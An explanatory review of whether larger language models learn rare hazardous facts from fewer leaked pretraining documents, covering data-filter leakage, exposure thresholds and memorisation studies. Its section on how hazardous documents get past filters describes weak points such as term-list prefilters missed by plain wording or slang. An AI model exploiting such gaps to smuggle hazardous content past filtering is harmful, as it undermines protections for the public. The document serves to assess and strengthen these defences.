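# Whether larger language models learn hazardous long-tail facts from fewer pretraining documents

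## What a filter leaves behind and what it means to learn from it

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure for large language models. The developer removes material on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, from the training text before training begins, reasoning that a model cannot pass on what it never learned. No filter catches every hazardous document, and how much a model learns from those that remain may depend on the model's size. This matters because developers usually test a filter on small models and then rely on it for large ones.

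### Training, size and data

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or fragment of a word, given the text so far. It computes these probabilities from its *parameters*, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. *Pretraining* is the first and longest phase of training. The model predicts each token in the corpus, and after every batch of text an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. The loss on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 for a token predicted at 50% and 4.6 for one predicted at 1%. Researchers report the average over many tokens.

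Loss falls as the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examines the standard formula for this:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *E* is the loss that no increase in scale removes, and researchers fit the other constants to real training runs. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, adding parameters means training on fewer tokens. *Compute-optimal training* means choosing the *N* and *D* that give the lowest loss for the budget. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which drew on more than 400 trained models, concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. A model of 50 million parameters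 would then get one billion tokens, and a model of 500 million parameters would get ten billion and take a hundred times as much compute to train. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run. Still, a larger model is usually trained on more text too, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one difference to the other.

A *long-tail fact* is a fact that very few documents in the corpus state. Suppose a corpus has one million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, and 12 of them state the invented fact that the market clock in the village of Tarn Wick strikes thirteen at noon. If training raises the model's probability for the word "thirteen" from 1% to 50% in all 12, the average loss falls by about 0.00000005. Average loss is therefore nearly useless for finding out whether a model knows a particular rare fact, and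 someone has to ask the model about that fact directly.

An *exposure* is one instance of the model training on text that states the fact. Twelve such documents give 12 exposures if the model goes through the corpus once and 36 if it goes through three times. The *exposure threshold* is the number of exposures at which a given model recalls a fact at a stated rate, such as half the time. Recall may rise gradually through the threshold rather than jump there. Nobody can read every document in a real corpus, so researchers count *relevant documents*, which state the fact or probably do.

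### How hazardous documents get past a filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) to score every document for harmfulness, then removed those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. A filter's *recall* is the share of hazardous documents it removes, and its *precision* is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. The hazardous documents left in the training data are the *residual documents*, and their share of all hazardous documents is the *leakage rate*, which equals one minus recall.

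Cost is one reason for the misses. The classifier that scored best in tests by Chen and colleagues relied on a large commercial model that was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) saved money by screening every document for about 6,000 technical terms. In its two-stage version, only documents with at least two of those terms went on to a classifier, so a text that describes the same matter in everyday words passes without further review.

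Classifiers are also limited by their training examples. O'Brien and colleagues' expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear in a lecture transcript, a news story or an exam question. They widened the training set by having a language model rewrite papers into those formats, which helps with the formats people think to include. Because a harmless document can contain a hazardous passage, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens. They also point out that a classifier trained to detect text about the forbidden subject may miss text that improves a model's abilities in that subject without appearing to be about it.

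Published leakage rates call for caution for two reasons. First, developers compute recall on a labelled test set, which may contain easier documents than the corpus does. Chen and colleagues, who started with no labelled documents, tested their classifiers on synthetic ones and suspected this mismatch. Second, the rate is an average over a whole subject. If 600 documents state the fact about the Tarn Wick clock, and a filter meant to remove every mention of it has a recall of 98%, about what O'Brien and colleagues measured for their term list, 12 documents remain. But misses cluster, so the rate for a single fact can be much higher. If a different fact about the village appears only in ten forum posts, all written in slang that the filter does not recognise, the leakage rate for that fact is 100%, and the overall rate will hardly change.

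### Memorising, recalling and using

To say that a model "learned" the Tarn Wick fact can mean several things, and researchers test them differently.

*Verbatim memorisation* is the reproduction of a training passage word for word. The tester supplies the opening of a sentence from the corpus and checks whether the model continues it exactly. *Factual recall* is answering a question about the fact, in any wording, from the model's weights alone, such as "How many strokes does the market clock in Tarn Wick give at midday?" This test is closed-book. If the tester pastes the passage into the prompt, the test becomes open-book and measures reading, which a model can do without having seen the fact in training. *Using* the fact is harder still. If a sound recordist asks for a plan to capture one full noon strike at three seconds a stroke, the model has to recall unprompted that the clock strikes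 thirteen and allow 39 seconds.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses graded tests of this kind, built around passages on fictional subjects such as a government of Mars. Some test items repeat a training sentence exactly, some paraphrase it, and some require combining information from several sentences. Items of the last type partly test whether a model can use what it learned, but they are still fill-in-the-blank exercises.

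A model that passes one kind of test may fail another. It may complete the sentence about the clock but fail the question, or answer the question without reproducing any of the original wording. For hazardous subjects, the important difference is between recalling a fact and being able to use it, and most published tests measure only recall. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the multiple-choice benchmark they used, which covers factual knowledge related to biological threats. Causing harm might also require skills such as operating tools or interpreting images.

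The test format also matters. Guessing on a question with four options scores 25%. At or near this level, called the *floor*, a test cannot separate slight knowledge from none. Badly made questions let a model score higher without knowing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original benchmark, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a *cloze* format, in which the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer separately, without showing it the list. Chang and colleagues tracked the probability of the right answer directly, which can detect smaller gains. Training might raise the probability of "thirteen" from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, and the model would still answer wrongly nearly every time.

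### Three meanings of "fewer documents"

The statement that larger models learn rare facts from fewer documents runs together at least three claims:

- *More facts*: after the same training, a larger model knows more facts than a smaller one.
- *Fewer exposures*: a larger model has a lower exposure threshold for a given fact.
- *Smaller share*: a larger model can learn the fact when a smaller fraction of its corpus states it.

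Learning more facts is the weakest of these. A larger model might answer more questions than a smaller one because it does better on facts with hundreds of relevant documents, even if neither model can answer questions about facts stated only ten times. A higher average score therefore doesn't prove that the larger model needs fewer documents to learn a long-tail fact.

If both models train once on the same million documents, needing half as many exposures is the same as needing half the share. The two measures differ when the larger model gets a larger corpus, as compute-optimal training prescribes, because the same number of exposures is then a smaller share. The additional text can also cause more *interference*, which is the weakening of what a model has learned by later updates on other text. An exposure threshold therefore depends on both the model and the training run, and the same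 model may have a different threshold on a different corpus.

The following numbers for the Tarn Wick clock are made up. Each document provides one exposure. The small model has 50 million parameters and the large one has 500 million.

| Training run | Documents in corpus | Exposures needed | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 million | 20 | 20 per million |
| Large model, same corpus | 1 million | 10 | 10 per million |
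| Large model, bigger corpus, light interference | 10 million | 15 | 1.5 per million |
| Large model, bigger corpus, heavy interference | 10 million | 250 | 25 per million |

If the million-document corpus contains 12 relevant documents, the large model learns the fact because it needs only 10, while the small model, which needs 20, does not. Now suppose the large model is trained on its own corpus, and interference is so heavy that it needs 25 relevant documents per million, more than the small model's 20. The large model still learns more than the small one from the same training, but it does not need a smaller share of relevant documents in its own corpus.

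With light interference, the smaller-share claim holds by a wide margin. It would hold even if the large model needed 100 exposures on its bigger corpus, five times the small model's count, because that is 10 per million. In general, if the corpus grows tenfold, the share needed falls whenever the number of exposures needed grows less than tenfold. Anyone weighing evidence for one of these claims therefore has to check whether the models being compared were trained on the same text.

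### Two explanations of a small model's ignorance

Training a large model for each candidate filter would be too expensive. Developers instead use a *proxy run*, a small pretraining run used to predict how the filter would affect a much larger model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, report that data teams at leading AI companies routinely choose training data this way. They worry that a small change in training settings can reverse which dataset looks better. Rare facts pose another problem, which choosing settings carefully would not solve on its own.

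Suppose that a small model pretrained on filtered data scores at the floor on questions about the filtered subject. The filter may have removed every document on the subject, in which case a larger model trained on the same data would have nothing to learn from either. Alternatively, some documents may remain, but too few for the small model to learn from. In the example, the filter leaves 12 documents about the clock. The small model needs 20 to learn the fact and the large model needs 10, so only the large model learns it. The proxy run shows only that the number of remaining documents is below the small model's threshold, but the developer needs to know whether it is also below the large model's.

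The usual control does not settle this. Researchers train a second small model on unfiltered data and show that it scores well, which proves that the model can learn the subject from all 600 exposures, but not whether 12 would be enough. (If the unfiltered model also scores at the floor, the comparison is uninformative, and Rathi and Radford left their smaller models out of question-answering tests for this reason.) A better control would add harmless invented facts to the proxy run's training data, each in about as many documents as are suspected to have leaked through the filter. If the small model learned those facts but still knew nothing of the filtered subject, clean data would become the more likely explanation.

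Researchers who work on filtering have raised the concern themselves. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) warns that even small amounts of mislabelled text could produce dangerous capabilities, because larger models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a trend that looks favourable at small scale could reverse once models are large enough to learn from the few samples the filter misses. *DETER* (2026), which studies a method for suppressing a subject during pretraining, notes that the model can still learn from missed documents as usual, and that its experiments, on models of up to about one billion parameters, do not establish what happens at larger scales.

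Alternatively, the larger corpus may dilute the leaked text enough to cancel the larger model's advantage. Chang and colleagues give one reason to take this possibility seriously. They hypothesise a "learnability threshold", which, unlike the exposure threshold, is an interval. If exposures are further apart than this, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, however long training continues. Twelve documents spread over one million appear about once every 83,000 documents. Spread over ten million, they appear about once every 830,000, so the model has to retain each small gain through ten times as many updates on other text.

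Dilution in this sense assumes that the number of residual documents stays fixed as the corpus grows. It may grow too, because a bigger corpus may contain more hazardous documents, and the filter would then miss more of them. In the made-up numbers, a large model trained on ten million documents, 12 of them residual, does not learn the fact even under light interference, where it needs 15. If the number of residual documents grows with the corpus to 120, the model learns the fact under light interference but not under heavy interference, where it needs 250.

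## Counting documents in real training corpora

Researchers can test whether model size changes the number of documents needed to learn a fact by counting the documents that state the fact in existing models' training corpora, then asking each model about it. This lets them study very large models without paying to train them. But they can't control how often each fact appears, and a fact with ten relevant documents may differ in other ways from a fact with ten thousand.

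### Matching questions to documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the documents in five text collections that mention both a question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the names with an *entity linker*, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database drawn from Wikipedia, so different names for one person count as the same person. The linker took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores.

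A document can mention both names without stating the fact. An essay on Dante's exile from Florence would count towards the birthplace question even if it never said where he was born. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues picked 300 TriviaQA questions at random and read one supposedly relevant document for each. They found enough information to answer the question in 33% of the documents, and something relevant but insufficient in another 27%. They count both groups in their reported precision of about 60%, but the 33% figure is the better measure of exposures to the fact. If it holds for rare facts, a count of ten means three or four documents that state the answer. The linker also misses some relevant documents, such as those that refer to Dante only as "the poet".

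### Accuracy by count and by size

The main results concern BLOOM, a family of open models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, all trained on a public corpus called ROOTS. Each prompt contained four example questions with answers, then the test question, and the model's answer had to match exactly. On TriviaQA, BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose gradually from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. The other model families and the other question set showed the same pattern.

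Kandpal and colleagues found that rare questions were easier than common ones, not harder, when the relevant text was provided. Human annotators who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo, another open model family, also did better on rare questions than on common ones when the researchers put the right paragraph in the prompt. The models could answer questions about rare facts from a supplied text, but they had not learned those facts in pretraining.

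Comparing exposure thresholds requires finding how many documents each model needs to reach the same accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the small model must have scored below 25%. The large model did at least as well on questions with only about ten relevant documents. At face value, it matched the small model with about a ten-thousandth of the documents.

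The true ratio is probably much smaller. A model with 560 million parameters is generally poor at answering questions, so it may have learned some facts that it could not produce in the required form. The counts are also least reliable for very common names. Thousands of documents mention both France and Paris without stating the fact being tested, so 100,000 relevant documents may contain far fewer statements of that fact. These problems are less likely to account for the direction of the difference, because both models trained on the same corpus.

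### Deleting the documents and training again

To test whether the correlation between document count and accuracy is causal, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). They then deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a new model of the same kind on the rest.

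The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had had few, the two models differed little, because the first model had done poorly on them too. (The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, which accounts for a little of the gap.)

This was in effect a filtering experiment on harmless facts, and it has the weakness of a proxy run because Kandpal and colleagues did not repeat it with a larger model. It shows that documents cause recall of common facts, but not whether the few documents behind a rare fact would have taught that fact to a larger model.

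### A forecast of 10^18 parameters

For rare facts, then, the evidence on size comes from the existing models. Larger BLOOM models answered more questions about rare facts correctly. Kandpal and colleagues took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy on them against the logarithm of model size. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), so each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

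The slope was shallow, however. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 (one quintillion) parameters to match people or a good specialised system on these questions. In their introduction they give the size as one quadrillion (10^15), a thousand times smaller. Their appendix shows that the estimate changes with the model family and the question set, which may explain the mismatch. Both numbers are far beyond the model sizes in the data. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and 10^18 parameters is nearly six million times the size of the largest.

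Later models have made the forecast look much too pessimistic. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) described TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated and introduced SimpleQA, a harder set of 4,326 short questions on which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions and corrected wrong answers, for use without search or other tools. Epoch AI's results page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists a score of 74% on this version for that Google model, released in February 2026, and a best score of 94% for any model. Artificial Analysis runs a different closed-book test, with questions from fields such as law, health and engineering, and has removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a best accuracy of 68% after that change, for Claude Fable 5.1.

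None of these models can have close to a quadrillion parameters. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model of that size would take about 10^32 arithmetic operations to train, far more than any training run to date. The extrapolation has failed as a forecast of how big a model must be to answer obscure questions well.

It is less clear that it has failed for facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, because the newer tests do not sort questions by document count. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, the original question writers looked for questions that were difficult for GPT-4, but a difficult question need not be about a rare fact. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, includes a closed-book test that keeps only questions that are challenging for models. It also requires Wikipedia to support every answer, so that models have probably seen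 the fact in training, and Wikipedia's text is copied widely across the web. Leaked test questions could explain some high scores too, and Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on SimpleQA Verified material.

The scores on these tests would not show that exposure thresholds had fallen, even if every question were about a long-tail fact. Kandpal and colleagues drew their line through models that shared one corpus, so it describes the effect of increasing size while the text stays the same. In practice, the training text has changed too. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, BLOOM-176B needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Kandpal and colleagues put the training data of the largest models of the time at hundreds of billions of tokens. Developers who train on more text, or repeat the best of it, give their models more exposures to each fact.

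Scores also vary between models for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Until August 2026, Epoch AI gave models only the question, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI now tells models that a wrong guess carries no penalty, which has cut refusals to under 1% on average, but large differences in score remain. An Anthropic model released two weeks before Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same score on Epoch AI's index of general capability but only 47% on SimpleQA Verified. Among Google's lighter Flash models, Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash* reports a score of 67% and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports 66%, although the second model came out five months later and has a higher capability score. Factual recall may depend on size more than general capability does, but this is a guess because the companies do not publish the sizes.

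### Several sizes on one corpus

A better comparison holds the corpus fixed, varies the model and counts facts directly. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on the same text, about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia, in a single pass. The models covered four network designs, each in a small size (172 to 247 million parameters) and a medium size (355 to 432 million). For each fact, the researchers counted the sentences, rather than documents, that name both things the fact connects. They tested recall in the cloze format, using several versions of a sentence such as "The capital of Uganda is ...", each ending with a different city.

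On facts with fewer than 1,024 sentences, the medium model beat the small one in all four designs, by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. On facts with more sentences, the medium model did better in two designs and worse in the other two, and all eight models scored between 79% and 89%. This pattern is expected if larger models have lower exposure thresholds, because a fact that appears thousands of times is above the threshold for both sizes. Christoph and colleagues report that the larger models were also ahead in the groups with 128 or fewer sentences, so the advantage did not come only from facts with hundreds of sentences.

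They summarised each model with a curve for the probability of a correct answer after *x* sentences:

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

A higher *α* means that the model gains more from each additional sentence. The value was higher for the medium model in every design, rising for instance from 0.103 to 0.120 for Llama. Setting *F*(*x*) to 50% and solving for *x* turns each *α* into a number of sentences, which is the nearest thing to an exposure threshold that any of these studies offers:

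| Design | Small model | Sentences for 50% | Medium model | Sentences for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 840 | 355 million | 320 |
| Llama | 208 million | 240 | 360 million | 110 |
| xLSTM | 247 million | 720 | 406 million | 280 |
| Mamba2 | 172 million | 660 | 432 million | 210 |

On these figures, a model about twice as large needs a third to a half as many sentences. The comparison between sizes is more reliable than the numbers themselves, because the curve fits common facts badly. For the small Llama model, the curve gives 57% accuracy at 1,024 sentences and reaches 88.7% only at about 450 million, but the model scored 88.7% on facts with 1,024 sentences or more. The true halfway points are therefore probably lower than those in the table. The curve also gives a model a 12% chance of being right about a fact with no matching sentences. Some of those correct answers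 are lucky or educated guesses, and some come from sentences that state the fact without using the expected names.

A network's design matters about as much as doubling its size. The small Llama model had a slightly higher *α* than the medium GPT-2 and xLSTM models, which are 1.7 and 2 times as large. If a developer tests a filter on a small model and then trains a large one with a better design, the exposure threshold could therefore drop more than it would from the increase in size alone.

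All eight models trained on the same text, so the experiment does not test what happens when a larger model also trains on a larger corpus. The largest model has 432 million parameters, and Christoph and colleagues leave open whether the trend continues above one billion.

### Recalling academic papers

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested far larger models but had no access to the models' training data. They asked 38 models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". Their main analysis uses 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All 16 are *dense* models, which apply all their parameters to every token.

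An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the published record. Correct details raised the reference's score and contradicted ones lowered it. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by a rating of the paper's relevance to the topic, which gave a *quality* between 0 and 1. One of the authors co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four checked it against human judgement. It agreed with the human raters 94.4% of the time and never accepted an invented paper. All its errors were failures to confirm real papers, and the model had made at least one mistake in each of those references.

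As a stand-in for how often a topic appears in training data, Smith and colleagues used *S*, the number of scholarly works on the topic in a public catalogue, OpenAlex. It runs from 32 for rural school dropout prevention to 8.6 million for energy. Their formula combines it with *P*, the number of parameters:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Smith and colleagues do not state the unit of *P*, but the formula matches their scores only if *P* is in billions. They fitted it to 384 averages, one for each model on each topic, and it explains 60% of the variation (R² = 0.599). Size accounts for 42.1% and the number of works adds 17.8%, though these shares depend partly on which models and topics they chose. Their standard errors are also too small,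 as they acknowledge, because the formula treats each model's 24 results as independent.

Quality reaches one half when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at log₁₀*S* = (5.19 − 1.48 log₁₀*P*)/0.46. For three sizes of model this gives:

| Parameters | log₁₀*S* at half quality | Works on the topic | Position relative to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 8.1 | about 120 million | 13 times the largest topic |
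| 100 billion | 4.85 | about 70,000 | within the data |
| 1 trillion | 1.6 | about 40 | 2.5 times the largest fitted model |

Only the middle row is based on observations. Among model sizes within the data, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches half quality at about 220,000 works, and one with 405 billion reaches it at about 780. By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters reaches the same quality on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer works.

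These numbers are not exposure thresholds, because *S* counts works on a topic and the test concerns individual papers. A catalogue with 70,000 works on a topic does not state one paper's title and authors 70,000 times, since each new work mostly adds another paper to know about and repeats an older paper's details only if it cites it. A model asked for any ten references can also list the most famous ones, and even a narrow topic can have a few famous papers.

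Smith and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the number of mentions of each paper grows as *S* to the power δ, where δ is at most 1, but they cannot measure δ. If δ were 0.5, the formula would imply that a tenfold larger model needs about one-fortieth as many mentions of a paper, and if δ were 0.1, about half as many. The formula is consistent with both values, so it supports the claim that larger models know more about obscure topics but does not determine how many fewer exposures they need.

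The second test in *Predictable Confabulations* comes closer to individual facts. For each paper that a model recalled correctly, Smith and colleagues looked up how often other works cited it. A paper cited 2,000 times has its authors, title and year in about 2,000 reference lists, so its citation count roughly measures how many documents contain those details. The median was 2,419 citations for papers recalled by Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for those recalled by Llama 3.1 405B. Hermes, a version of the larger model that another developer trained further, had a median of 589. Across ten dense models with enough correct references to compare, the median fell by about 55% for every tenfold increase in size.

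Larger models therefore recall less-cited papers. How far this implies a lower threshold depends on which papers a model names, because the smaller Llama model may have learned some obscure papers but still name the famous ones first. Half of the papers that the 405-billion-parameter model recalled had more than 806 citations, far more than the dozen documents that might state a rare fact.

At the other extreme, small models had so little to draw on that they produced formulaic references. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22, and eight of its nine political science references were the same 1971 book with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for its first authors and listed a "Smith" under all 24 topics. A model this limited scores close to zero whether a topic has a thousand works or a million.

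The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below the quadrillion or quintillion parameters that Kandpal and colleagues estimated for rare trivia. The tasks differ, so the estimates do not contradict each other, but a gap this wide is a good reason to distrust any such extrapolation.

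### What counts in existing corpora cannot settle

The training data for most large models are secret. Kandpal and colleagues could search the actual corpora of BLOOM and GPT-Neo, but for GPT-3 they scaled up counts from a public collection they assumed was similar. Smith and colleagues relied on a catalogue of scholarly works for every model. If one company trained on millions of full-text papers and another on none, the same *S* would correspond to very different numbers of exposures.

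Larger models are often trained differently from smaller ones, and the results of Smith and colleagues show how much training can matter at a fixed size. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B had 0.05. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61, while Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, scored 0.36. Even two 70-billion-parameter Llama models from successive releases differed by 0.16. Quality tracks size more closely within a family (R² of 0.74 to 0.94), but two of the four families include only three sizes each. Training differences are much less of a concern for the BLOOM models and the eight trained by Christoph and colleagues, because each group shares a corpus. These two groups are the best evidence here that size itself lowers the threshold.

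The third difficulty is that counts of rare facts can miss documents that express the fact differently. A fact counted in five documents may appear in fifty, with the other forty-five using a nickname, a pronoun or a different language. These errors do not cancel out, because selecting the facts with the lowest counts also selects the facts that the count most underestimates. A model that recalls them will seem to have learned from fewer documents than it did. If larger models are better at connecting a fact to an unfamiliar wording, the same error will also exaggerate the difference between model sizes, measured in documents.

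Models may also learn more easily from documents about common facts than from documents about rare ones. Widely known facts tend to appear in short, plain sentences, while an obscure fact may appear once in the middle of a technical paragraph. The human annotators' high accuracy on rare questions rules out that the questions are harder, but it does not show that the training documents were equally clear. To separate the effect of the number of exposures from the effect of wording, researchers have to write the documents themselves and insert them into the training data a chosen number of times. This matters for filtering because an exposure threshold averaged over ordinary documents may not apply to the unusually worded documents that a filter misses.

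## Word-for-word memorisation in models of different sizes

Documents that state a fact are hard to count because the fact can be worded in many ways. Exact copies of a passage are easier to find, and a computer can check whether a model reproduces one. Researchers have therefore been able to compare models of different sizes on very large samples of their own training text. The results show more directly than the document counts do that larger models need fewer exposures to reproduce text, but they don't measure factual recall.

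### The extraction test

The tester prompts the model with the first part of a passage from the training corpus and lets it continue by always choosing the most probable next token (*greedy decoding*). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the passage as *extractable* if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, match the original exactly. For the village of Tarn Wick, the tester might paste in the opening of a visitor's guide and check whether the model continues with the guide's exact sentence about the clock.

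Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models of four sizes, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on The Pile, a public text collection. Few passages in it have many copies, so they could have learned little about the effect of repetition from a random sample. Instead, they drew 1,000 passages from each of many narrow ranges of copy counts, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861. They repeated this for ten passage lengths, for roughly 500,000 passages in all.

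A model might correctly complete some passages, such as a sequence of consecutive numbers, without having memorised them. To measure how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

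### Size, copies and prompt length

Across the four GPT-Neo models, the share of extractable passages rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of model size, by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase. That figure averages over passages with from two to hundreds of copies, so on its own it does not show that larger models need fewer copies.

The effect was also smaller on ordinary text. When Carlini and colleagues sampled passages at random and supplied all but the last 50 of 1,000 tokens, the largest model completed 7% of them and the smallest 4%. GPT-2 XL, which was not trained on The Pile, completed 2%.

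Extraction also rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. With a 150-token prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of passages that had 100 copies, so its exposure threshold for exact reproduction was about 100. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies. Carlini and colleagues concluded that models of this size seldom memorise text that occurs once, but they expected models hundreds of times larger to memorise many passages with only a few copies.

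The largest model reproduced 33% of passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450, so a failed extraction test may mean only that the prompt was too short.

Other model families showed the same trend with size, but the amount they memorised varied widely. T5 models learn by filling in missing words, and one with 3 billion parameters memorised only 3.5% of passages that appeared 100 times in its training data. The OPT models trained on a corpus that partly overlaps with The Pile, with duplicates removed. The largest one tested, with 66 billion parameters, reproduced less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation or the change of corpus had outweighed this difference in size.

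### Near-copies count too

Developers usually remove duplicates before training, so most leaked documents will not have hundreds of identical copies. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus with and without repeated text. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, removing exact repeats cut memorisation from 3.6% to 1.2%. Removing them did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because some near-copies survived.

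*Near-duplicates*, which differ from a passage by a few words or characters, also distort copy counts. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 10% of the sequences with 32 exact copies in The Pile had more than 32 further near-duplicates. The search covered only sequences that had exact duplicates of their own, so the true number of near-duplicates is higher. A passage with 32 exact copies may have had 64 or more exposures, so thresholds based on exact copies are probably too low.

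Larger models may learn more from near-duplicates than smaller models trained on the same corpus. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared *gradients*, which give the direction in which training on a document would shift a model's parameters. They took 1,000 web texts and made altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, the gradients for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. In more capable models they were consistently more alike, so the effect of training on the translation was closer to that of training on the original again.

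If this applies to rare facts, ten differently worded forum posts about the Tarn Wick clock might work like ten repetitions for a large model but like ten unrelated texts for a small one. The large model would then need fewer documents even if both models needed the same number of exact copies. This is a conjecture, because Kazdan and colleagues measured gradients and did not test whether the models could recite text or answer questions.

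They also found that near-duplicates accumulate faster as a corpus grows. They measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of up to 100 million documents from an already deduplicated corpus. Similarity rose slowly in samples of up to about one million documents and much faster beyond ten million. A proxy run on a small sample would contain few near-duplicates, while the full run might contain many rewordings of a document that the filter missed.

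### Memorising sooner and forgetting less

The extraction results describe models that have finished training. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tracked models of six sizes during training, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They used a looser measure, counting a token as memorised if the model's top prediction for it, given the preceding text, was correct. They defined *T*(*N*, τ) as the number of times a model with *N* parameters must see each training example to memorise a share τ of the tokens. This is close to an exposure threshold, but for a whole corpus instead of a single fact.

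*T*(*N*, 0.9) fell with every increase in model size on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. Larger models still memorised faster when Tirumala and colleagues gave all sizes the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. But size made almost no difference at τ = 0.4, because every model reached that level within its first few passes through the text. The large models' advantage showed up after many repetitions, and a leaked document may appear only once or twice in a real pretraining run.

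Tirumala and colleagues also used a corpus of 39 billion tokens, which was too big to repeat, so they counted parameter updates instead. Larger models again needed fewer updates, but the 13-billion-parameter model processed two million tokens per update, four times as many as the smallest model, so it did not necessarily need less text. Larger models may also predict new text correctly because they are better at predicting English in general, rather than because they have memorised it.

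Random text removes this second problem, because it contains no patterns to learn. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that models with more parameters memorise more random sequences of zeros and ones, and memorise them faster. Better prediction therefore does not fully explain why larger models memorise faster, although the experiment does not show what happens when a model has to learn language at the same time.

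To study forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues paused training on the usual text, trained the model once on a batch of held-out articles, and then resumed. The model's accuracy on the batch fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The lowest accuracy it reached, which they call the *forgetting baseline*, rose with every increase in model size.

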